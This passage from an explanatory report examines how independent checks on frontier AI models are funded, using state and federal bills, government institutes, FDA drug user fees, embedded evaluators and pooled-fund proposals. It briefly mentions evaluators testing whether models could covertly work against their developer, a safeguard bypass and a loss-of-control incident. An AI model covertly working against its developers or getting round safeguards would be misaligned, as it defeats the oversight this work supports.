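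An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year the IVO must tell the state about changes in its funding that affect its independence. The law also gives a state agency new duties, including running working groups and revising its criteria as technology changes. The official digest marks the bill as containing no appropriation (a legislature's grant of public money), and the law sets no fee to cover the agency's work, so the agency will presumably have to fund it from its existing budget.

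Kalkar and colleagues list smaller experiments in two other states, a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs and a Virginia study of whether IVOs are useful. A second California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after release and draw on evidence from real use, because a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. They also want IVOs to examine how employers and public services use AI, since current laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves.

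### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would create the most demanding regular check on released models in the United States. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and is not yet law (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set requirements according to a developer's size. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit similar to Illinois's. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO for continuing assessment. Unlike a compliance audit, the IVO's assessment would cover whether the company's safety measures were adequate.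 The bill considers them adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks that remain after the measures are applied.

The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether those plans were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government a response that included the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted version of the assessment.

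The IVO would also have to monitor the model between reports. If new information, an unexpected ability or a material change to the model undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The government could also order an extra assessment after an incident. These rules would suit the problems of Fable 5's first month better than a single test before launch, because a new bypass could prompt a new assessment immediately.

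The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than state laws do. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would be much more likely to require a report. Developers would have 72 hours to submit it.

A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If its framework required the investigators and the government acted, the hypothetical developer that refused to spend $17 million on them could face more than $15 million in fines after 16 days. If the violation had only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, it would have to last more than 150 days for the expected fine to reach that level. The chance that an IVO noticed the missing staff would therefore matter more than the size of the largest fine.

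If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, the first six-monthly report might not arrive until the end of 2028. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year to hire an IVO, starting when Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If Commerce took the full 180 days and then licensed an IVO immediately, developers could wait until about the end of June 2028 to hire one.

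The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no statutory penalty for developers that monitor too little. It also cannot give a federal agency a reliable budget, because Congress controls appropriations.

The administration's earlier plans focused on testing models before release. The research group Data & Society criticised that focus in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*. It pointed out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that would do the testing, had itself called monitoring after release crucial. It also objected that a proposed working group on oversight would reportedly include only government and industry. A voluntary arrangement can start sooner than a law and may give officials access that no statute yet provides, but it depends on each developer being willing to continue, even after an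 embarrassing result.

### What public institutes have to spend

Governments also pay for their own experts. The clearest public figures for the three main bodies date from 2024 and 2025, before the rapid changes of 2026, so they show the rough scale of funding but may not match current budgets.

| Body | Funding or staff | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff | The 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets to March 2029 |
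| CAISI, under its earlier name | Up to $10 million in the budget Congress passed in March 2024 | Usually one year |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including people working on industrial policy and research | The EU's long-term budget runs to the end of 2027, with yearly budgets inside it |

The British figure was worth roughly $85 million, more than eight times the American one, although the two cover different years and CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST. Ten investigations as large as the Hugging Face inquiry, at $400,000 each for computing, would have used 40% of the American $10 million, before paying anyone to check the results. METR's $71 million in donor commitments is about seven times that appropriation, so donors sometimes provide more than governments do.

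None of the three bodies appears to publish how it divides its spending between unreleased and released models, but all three work on released ones. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023, some before release and others afterwards. CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, when anyone could already download them, and NIST continued testing Fable 5's safeguards after the June bypass. The EU AI Office deals mainly with models on the market, because the duties it enforces last as long as a developer offers a model in the EU. Its staff also spend time writing guidance, reviewing documents and running policy programmes.

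Government testers are publicly funded but still depend on developers' cooperation. They can test a downloadable model without permission, but the British and American institutes have mostly examined unreleased models and internal safeguards through voluntary agreements. The EU has stronger powers to demand information and access. To use them, its regulator needs staff who know what to ask for, and it may struggle to hire them because it competes with METR and the developers for the same people.

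### How a renewal date threatened the CVE list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is an example from cybersecurity of shared safety work that depends on one public contract. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies, researchers and security tools can all use the same reference for it. Contributors added about 40,000 entries in 2024. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the programme with money from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

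On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day and had not been renewed. A break in service could have delayed new numbers and disrupted the databases and security tools that rely on them. Security teams around the world had to start planning for a break within hours. CISA then used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, and the service did not stop.

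The list was at risk mainly because one agency paid for it, even though almost everyone in the field depended on it. The public learned of the problem a day before the money was due to run out, and the extension set a new deadline of March 2026. A similar scare could harm an AI incident database or a public monitoring team even if the money arrived in time, because staff would look for other jobs and companies might hesitate to build the service into their response plans.

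Several groups then looked for ways to rely less on a single sponsor. Some members of the CVE board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to host the programme more independently. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been building since before the scare. In September CISA said it was considering more varied funding, but argued that the programme should remain a public good under government leadership.

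With these changes, a second database can keep working if one sponsor leaves, but two lists that number flaws differently would lose much of the benefit of a common list. AI incident databases already use different criteria. Funding several would make a total shutdown less likely, but nobody could combine their records without shared definitions and identifiers.

### Independence from companies, dependence on politics

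Government funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest in safety testing. Officials who test a model do not need its developer to renew a contract, and their institute's budget does not shrink when a critical report lowers the developer's share price. Governments can also fund research on slow-developing harms that no company or donor has much reason to study.

But a government has its own interests, which may include helping domestic AI companies grow, using their models, or avoiding a finding that embarrasses an ally. In January 2025, the Trump administration rolled back the previous government's AI oversight rules. That June it renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and put more emphasis on standards, national security and American competitiveness in its mission. The centre had important new work by 2026, but people designing a monitoring programme under one administration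 could not have assumed that the next would want the same evidence.

Britain's institute has had more continuity. It began under a Conservative government and kept operating after Labour won the 2024 election, although in February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and put more emphasis on crime and national security. A multi-year budget is better at keeping a team in place than at protecting a particular line of research, because ministers can still change priorities within it.

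American agencies can also face gaps in funding because Congress usually appropriates money for one year at a time and often misses its own deadline. In autumn 2025, a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government for 43 days. Agencies without current funding generally have to suspend work that does not protect life or property. Released models remain in use during a shutdown, and attackers can still exploit any bypass they find.

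User fees can reduce this dependence because developers owe them every year, whether or not the legislature is paying attention to AI. Legislators may still control how an agency spends the money, and a fee may not cover safety work after release. US drug regulators' fees, for example, once paid for approvals but not for later safety work. The New York and Illinois fees do continue after a launch, but only a few developers are large enough to pay them, so losing one would raise the others' shares.

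Federal action may end those fees. DWT notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The FRONTIER Act would go further and bar states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets.

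The federal bill would replace them with stronger duties but weaker funding for the regulator. The bill's fee would cover only the cost of registering developers. Licensing IVOs, reading their six-monthly reports and investigating incidents would depend on other funding, most likely annual appropriations. A developer could therefore be paying its IVO for reports that the regulator has no budget to read.

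## What happened when drug-safety money was tied to approval?

A regulator can collect a lot of money in fees from companies and still be short of staff to monitor products already on sale. The best-documented case is American drug regulation. Since 1993, drug companies have paid user fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines can be sold in the United States and monitors them for harm afterwards. For the first ten years, the law barred the FDA from spending any of this money on safety work after a drug's approval.

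### Paying for faster decisions

Thaul (2008), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, traces user fees to the late 1980s, when FDA took a median of 29 months to decide whether to approve a new drug. FDA blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million. Companies had long opposed fees because they feared the money would go to the Treasury instead of FDA. They accepted fees in 1992 in return for review deadlines and a promise that the money would add to public funding rather than replace it.

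The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 created three fees, each meant to raise a third of the total:

- a fee for each application, about $100,000 in the first year
- a yearly fee for each factory
- a yearly fee for each covered drug already on sale

In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months, and 90% of applications for drugs that could offer a significant medical advance within six. The second act, in 1997, shortened the 12-month target to ten months. Delay cost a company $10 million a month, so a $100,000 fee equaled about seven hours of delay and was clearly worth paying for a faster review.

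FDA's median approval time for ordinary drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. FDA could meet a deadline without approving the drug if it sent the company a list of unresolved problems, which started another round of review. The share of ordinary applications it approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

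Two of the three fees were charged on factories and existing products, so companies kept paying long after an approval. But FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications. It could collect a fee every year on an eight-year-old drug and still not be allowed to use that money to pay anyone to look for the drug's side effects.

Each act lasts five years. Before it expires, the FDA negotiates new goals with the industry, and Congress has to pass a new law, which it has done six times, most recently in 2022. If Congress failed to pass one, the FDA would lose the fees and probably many of the reviewers whose salaries they cover.

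### Where the new staff went

In 2006 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, examined the effects on drug safety. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* shows how unevenly the agency's staff had grown. The committee's percentages, 125% and 75%, are slightly off, so the table gives corrected ones.

| FDA staff | 1996 | 2004 | Added | Increase |
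|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-funded staff reviewing new drugs | 600 | 1,320 | 720 | 120% |
| Staff of the drug safety office | 52 | 90 | 38 | 73% |

FDA added about 19 reviewers for every person it added to the safety office, but that office did only part of the safety work on approved drugs. FDA estimated that the equivalent of 393 full-time staff did this work in 2004, compared with 700 who worked on safety before approval. Much of the safety office's growth may also have come late. The third act relaxed the spending rule in October 2002, and FDA planned to use the newly available money to hire 35 people over the next two years.

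Another rule made the imbalance worse. The first act let FDA collect fees only if it spent at least as much public money on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. This was meant to stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to cut public funding. FDA could not work out its exact spending until the year was over, so it spent extra to be safe. It exceeded the minimum by 3 to 10% in seven of the first nine years, and by 23% and 18% in the other two. From 1994 to 2001 it also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had ordered but not funded.

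FDA had to cut other work to cover these costs. GAO reports that between 1992 and 2000 the staff reviewing drugs and biological products grew from 1,277 to 2,346, while the rest of FDA's staff fell from 7,736 to 6,571. For example, FDA inspected fewer medical device makers. GAO doesn't say how much of the staff cut came from monitoring approved drugs.

A guaranteed minimum for one activity can easily reduce the money left for others. Suppose an agency receives $100 million a year and must spend $60 million of it, adjusted for inflation, on reviews. If costs rise by 3% a year and the total stays the same, reviews will take almost $70 million after five years. The remaining $30 million or so will buy about a third less than the original $40 million did.

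The fee law was one cause. Another was that Congress kept public funding for FDA's human drugs programme roughly flat after inflation, though it could have paid for more safety work from taxes. According to Thaul's figures, tax-funded positions in the programme fell from 2,390 in 1992 to 1,772 in 2007, while fee-funded positions rose from zero to 1,143.

### Did faster approval let through more dangerous drugs?

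Some consumer and patient groups feared that the deadlines were pushing FDA to approve unsafe drugs, so GAO counted how many newly approved drugs later left the market for safety reasons. The last three rates in the table are GAO's, as are the totals for the eight years before the fees (6 of 193 drugs) and the eight years after (9 of 259). The other figures are calculated from those.

| Years of approval | Fees in force | Drugs later withdrawn | Rate |
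|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | None | 4 of 91 | 4.40% |
| 1989–1992 | None | 2 of 102 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | First act | 2 of 128 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | Second act | 7 of 131 | 5.34% |

The rate more than tripled between the last two groups, but it rose only from 3.10% to 3.47% between the two eight-year periods. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 259 later drugs would have left the market instead of nine.

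FDA objected that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the four-year groups contained too few withdrawals to be reliable. GAO acknowledged the small numbers but stood by its analysis. FDA's objection seems right, especially since the rate for 1985 to 1988, before the fees began, was almost as high as the rate for 1997 to 2000. But when GAO reported, there had been little time for problems to emerge with drugs approved in 2000, so the later rate could still have risen.

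Even a clear increase in withdrawals would not have shown that hurried reviews were to blame. Americans were taking more medicines, with prescriptions rising from 1.9 billion in 1992 to 3.1 billion in 2001. They were also increasingly the first in the world to use new drugs, so they encountered problems that might once have appeared abroad. The date of a withdrawal also depends partly on what else is available. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until FDA had approved safer alternatives.

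Better monitoring can also raise the number of withdrawals. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009, found no change in the withdrawal rate from one five-year period to the next. But reports of side effects rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. One possible explanation is that monitoring improved while reviews became less strict, but the study concluded that only the regulator's internal documents could settle the question.

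Withdrawal rates are also weak evidence of the effects of the ban on spending fees after approval. The most likely effect of too little monitoring is that a dangerous drug stays on sale for longer, and GAO did not measure how long FDA took to notice each problem. The staffing figures are better evidence because the law directly controlled which work FDA could fund with the fees. They show that the money went mainly to reviews, but they don't measure how many patients were harmed as a result.

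### The repair

The third act, in 2002, let FDA spend fees on monitoring a drug for its first two years on the market, or three if the drug needed precautions beyond an ordinary label. Only drugs approved after October 1, 2002 qualified. FDA planned to spend about $71 million on this monitoring over five years and to hire 100 people. It planned to spend $11.1 million in 2004, about 7% of the $167 million in fees that its human drugs programme received that year.

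FDA officials defended the short period by pointing out that most side effects had been found within two or three years. Yet GAO lists 14 drugs that left the market for safety reasons between 1992 and 2001, five of them at least four years after approval. The diet drug Pondimin stayed on the market for 24 years. FDA had approved it only for short-term use, but doctors increasingly prescribed it long-term with another diet drug, and the combination could damage heart valves. Monitoring that stopped after three years would have missed this danger because it came from a later change in how doctors used the drug.

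The 2002 rule also excluded the arthritis drug Vioxx, which was already on sale. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. The public outcry led to calls for better ways to detect side effects.

In 2007 Congress removed the time limit, so FDA could use the fees to monitor a drug for as long as it was on sale. FDA's *PDUFA Fact Sheet* had proposed $29.3 million a year for drug safety, about 7% of the planned fees. The final law added $225 million for drug safety over five years, an average of $45 million a year. It also let FDA spend fees on databases, analytical tools and enforcement. In 2008 fees still covered only 25.3% of the drug programme's budget for work after approval, compared with 58% of its budget for work before approval.

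The 2007 law also required a national system for finding risks in drugs already on sale, and FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year. Sentinel has relied mainly on health insurance claims, which record what patients were prescribed and what doctors later treated them for. Researchers can use these records to check whether people who took a drug developed a condition more often than similar people who didn't take it. They don't have to wait for a doctor to report a suspected problem or for the manufacturer to investigate.

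Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December 2025 meeting with industry. The analyses contributed to 12 changes to drug labels, four public safety notices and one withdrawal, among other things. The single withdrawal is not a sign of failure, because an analysis that finds no problem can also be useful.

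FDA's new powers had less effect than the new money. The 2007 law let FDA order companies to study their drugs after approval and fine those that did not finish. As of 2018, FDA had never imposed such a fine, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*. *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* found no improvement in FDA's oversight of these studies between 2009–2010 and 2011–2014.

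### The fees today

Since a 2017 change in the law, annual charges on approved drugs have provided 80% of the fee revenue and application fees the other 20%. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fiscal year 2027 charges as $416,857 for each approved drug and $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports expected revenue of about $1.5 billion.

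The new division makes FDA's income less dependent on the number of new drugs. Between 1998 and 2002, FDA collected about $57 million less than it expected because companies submitted fewer applications. It now also keeps a reserve worth ten weeks of operations. In its *Five-Year Financial Plan*, FDA stresses that it pools the payments and that they are "not a fee for service", so a company that pays for an approved drug is not buying monitoring of that drug.

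FDA's published goals still favour approval. The *Performance Report to Congress* records that the agency met all ten of its review goals for fiscal year 2024, but notes that the user-fee goals do not capture continuing safety monitoring. A few goals concern approved drugs, such as a deadline for commenting on companies' plans to assess their safety measures. But unlike a late review, a slow search for side effects usually doesn't break a public commitment.

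### Industry's influence over the budget

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted Congress to pay for the expanded safety work from general taxation. Critics inside and outside FDA feared that an agency dependent on drug companies' fees would feel obliged to please the companies. Some staff told the committee that the fees had no effect on their daily work. Others worried about the deadlines, or about losing their jobs if dissatisfied companies persuaded Congress to end the fees. Even the industry's trade association had worried in 2000 that the public might think companies were running the programme.

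The committee was most troubled by the restrictions on how FDA could spend the fees, and wanted most of them removed if Congress would not provide enough public money. It also suggested a tax on prescriptions. At ten cents each, a billion prescriptions would raise $100 million, and the 3.1 billion that GAO reports for 2001 would raise $310 million. But patients would ultimately pay the tax, and it would take a larger share of income from poorer people.

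General taxation is also risky, because a drop in public funding could bring back the long waits of the 1980s. It was also hard to know how much funding to ask for, because federal agencies by convention do not publicly request more than the president's budget proposes. The National Academies committee therefore could not find out how much FDA's leaders thought the work required.

Fees paid for 7% of the costs of FDA's drug review programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). FDA and the industry negotiate the terms, which Congress has generally accepted unchanged. The 2007 law brought patient and consumer groups into the consultations, but the companies still negotiate with FDA directly.

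In the latest negotiations, FDA proposed in December 2025 to keep the existing fee funding for Sentinel's operations and to use some of it for ten staff who would take over work from contractors. Company representatives supported Sentinel but wanted to know how much public money went into it, and repeated that fees should supplement that money. According to its December 10 minutes, FDA declined to break down staffing by project. The two sides still disagreed about resources a week later but, according to FDA, had agreed in principle by January 28, 2026.

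The companies also wanted Sentinel to answer more safety questions so that it could replace studies they would otherwise have to run. That gives them a good reason to fund the system, but it could also let them save money by skipping more detailed research.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the resulting agreement for 2028 to 2032, which would continue support for Sentinel. FDA cannot collect fees after September 2027 unless Congress passes another law. Sentinel launched nearly two decades ago and still depends partly on an agreement with the companies whose drugs it monitors.

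### Differences between drugs and AI models

A tablet sold today normally has the same active ingredient as one sold ten years ago, so evidence about its side effects accumulates. Test results for an AI model go out of date faster because developers keep updating it. Hosted models are also in service for less time than drugs. The three-year limit was too short for Pondimin, but it would have covered the entire period that the Claude and GPT models discussed earlier were in service, though not the entire period that open-weight copies remain in use.

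Drug companies pay FDA partly because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. Developers do not need a licence from an American regulator to release a frontier model, so a fee cannot buy them a faster decision. A version of drug user fees for AI would need another way to make developers pay. The lack of licensing could also have an advantage, because the regulator would have no approval deadlines drawing its staff away from released models.

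Medical records may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Insurers already kept the claims that Sentinel uses, which link a patient to a drug and to later treatment. Even so, FDA told the companies that when it could not use Sentinel to answer a safety question, the reason was usually gaps in the claims data and in its methods. AI developers' logs rarely show what happened to people afterwards, so a regulator with $45 million a year for monitoring AI would have to spend some of it on having such records collected and linked before it could look for harm.

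## Could developers pay for outside checks through a common fund?

American drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but they don't choose which of its scientists review their products. Frontier AI developers have much more control over outside checks. They usually choose the evaluator and agree with it on what it may examine and for how long, and they may also supply the computing power. With a common fund, developers would still pay, but someone else would hire the evaluators. No such fund appears to exist yet for assessing frontier models, so the evidence comes from proposals and other industries.

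### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can examine internal systems and question staff. The developer can also protect its secrets more easily there than if it gave evaluators access over the internet.

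The table shows the main arrangements the two companies had announced by mid-November. The Anthropic rows draw mostly on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI rows mostly on announcements that the blogger Zvi (thezvi) quotes at length.

| Evaluator and host | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
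| SecureBio, for Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests models and their safeguards | Terms still unsettled in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
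| METR at OpenAI | Looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

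The evaluators get their money in different ways. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. METR relies on donations. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with computing for their tests, but the prices of its four agreements don't seem to be public. At AVERI's planned cost of about $464,000 per person per year, Apollo's team would cost about $930,000 for the four months, not counting computing.

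Evaluators that refuse fees often still accept free computing. AVERI took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind and turns down cash from frontier companies and their executives. But it accepts free use of models from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

OpenAI's agreements may do little for models that customers already use. Apollo and Transluce will have access to some public models, but OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. METR has a wider remit at Anthropic, so it could at least ask how the company looks after its older models.

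OpenAI also selects the employees that Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

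The right to publish was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

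Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which would tell readers that something was missing but not how serious it was.

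### What can go wrong when the assessed company pays

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees may lose a client each time it publishes a critical report. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, warns in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators that rely on the large developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour.

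Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. A bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to be generous, and many securities backed by risky mortgages were rated AAA. Investors relied on those grades, and when the housing market collapsed, the securities lost much of their value.

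Letting developers shop around for an evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing. A developer that must accept one evaluator has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it can hire four and publish only the best report, the chance rises to 59%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. It would lose that advantage if it had to publish all four reports or if somebody else picked the evaluator.

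AI evaluators may have even less bargaining power than the rating agencies did. A bank generally needed a rating to sell these securities widely, but an American developer can release a model without any outside assessment, at least until the Illinois audits start. If an evaluator asks for too much access, the developer can hire a less demanding one or do without.

Evaluators can have financial ties to developers besides fees. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September 2026 asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture probably doesn't meet that condition, because it has a business group devoted to helping clients use Anthropic's technology. An evaluator also has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it. Zvi cites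 a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic lists financial independence as one of four conditions for a good evaluator, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this view to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, before the autumn's public pressure. The company has not committed a sum to such a pool.

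Anthropic also compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently inside large banks. But those examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't choose or remove them.

### A compulsory fund, step by step

Kalkar and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for separating payment from control. It starts with a law that requires companies to pay in advance and lets the fund pursue those that don't. The fee would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families a company has, how much they change and how complex the assessments are. A sliding scale would reduce the burden on smaller firms.

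A designation body would then decide which evaluators are qualified to act as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. The administrator would be part of the designation body but have its own governance, in which developers and evaluators would have no role. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would examine its accounts every year.

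When a model needed an assessment, evaluators would bid by submitting a written plan that named the exact version of the system, the question to be answered, the methods and the evidence required. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare prices. If several good bids remained, the committee could rotate the work between evaluators or choose competitively. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one.

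The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect and submitted its final assessment. Payment would depend on whether qualified people had followed the plan and justified any changes. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would also pay an evaluator that concluded the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not get a pass by withholding documents.

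The fund would have five accounts:

- core verification, for the planned assessments
- a protected reserve, for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting
- shared methods and new entrants, for training, reusable tests and better ways of giving access
- public reporting, for compiling findings across companies
- administration and oversight, including security and appeals

The protected reserve matters most for released models. The fund would draw on it when documented risks or evidence met preset conditions, and neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator could veto its use. For example, if a developer claimed to have fixed a flaw that an evaluator found in March, the reserve could pay for another test in May, even if the next planned assessment was not until the following year.

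Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest a total budget or a share for each account, so readers cannot tell how many incidents the reserve could handle. They also acknowledge that several institutions in the plan do not exist yet. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act would designate or license evaluators, but neither creates a pool to pay them.

### The AI Assessment Fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie had proposed a simpler version in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading companies would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Donors could add money.

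At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as the average fees large American companies pay for financial audits.

Their plan could start sooner because it doesn't need a law. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has a fund for AI safety research, bring together the first members and provide the initial money. They want a separate nonprofit to run the fund, partly because pooling money among competitors can raise antitrust concerns. They would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

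Companies could still refuse to join, or leave when they disliked a report. If five companies contributed equally and one left, the other four would each have to pay 25% more to keep the budget the same. If a second left, the remaining three would each have to pay 67% more than at the start. A company that left would save its fee and could still benefit if the fund's work made the public trust AI more.

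### Compulsory and voluntary money elsewhere

The United States has already used compulsory fees to fund oversight of financial auditing. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit public companies.

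Public companies and securities brokers have to pay a fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and can face legal action if they don't. A company that dislikes the PCAOB's findings therefore can't cut the board's funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator, oversees the PCAOB and its budget. This arrangement shows that a law can make an industry pay for supervision by a nonprofit that the industry doesn't control.

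The PCAOB is weaker evidence for the rest of the plan by Kalkar and colleagues. Its fees pay for checking auditors' work, but public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so its experience doesn't show whether a central administrator can assign evaluators well. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the comparison more narrowly, to recommend an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It treats finding other ways to pay auditors as a separate and urgent problem.

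British financial regulation offers a precedent for making a company pay for an unplanned review. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a bank or another firm it regulates. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator with a similar power could order an investigation after an incident without paying for it from its own budget.

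A company can voluntarily fund an outside check on itself, as Meta did with its Oversight Board. The board hears appeals from users about decisions to remove or keep content on Meta's platforms. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, or nearly $22 million a year on average. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees have to agree before anyone can end one. This meant Meta could not punish a critical member by stopping their pay.

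The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, which Meta did again in 2026. An irrevocable trust protects only the money that the company has already paid in. If the board needed a new contribution next year, it might hesitate to criticise Meta this year. The PCAOB's compulsory fee avoids that problem, although legislators can still change the law behind it.

Garment brands have also pooled money voluntarily. Signatories to the International Accord, an agreement on safety in textile factories, pay fees on a sliding scale towards a shared secretariat and national programmes. Competitors can evidently agree to fund shared safety work, but brands that don't sign the Accord pay no fee.

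### From snapshots to continuous checks

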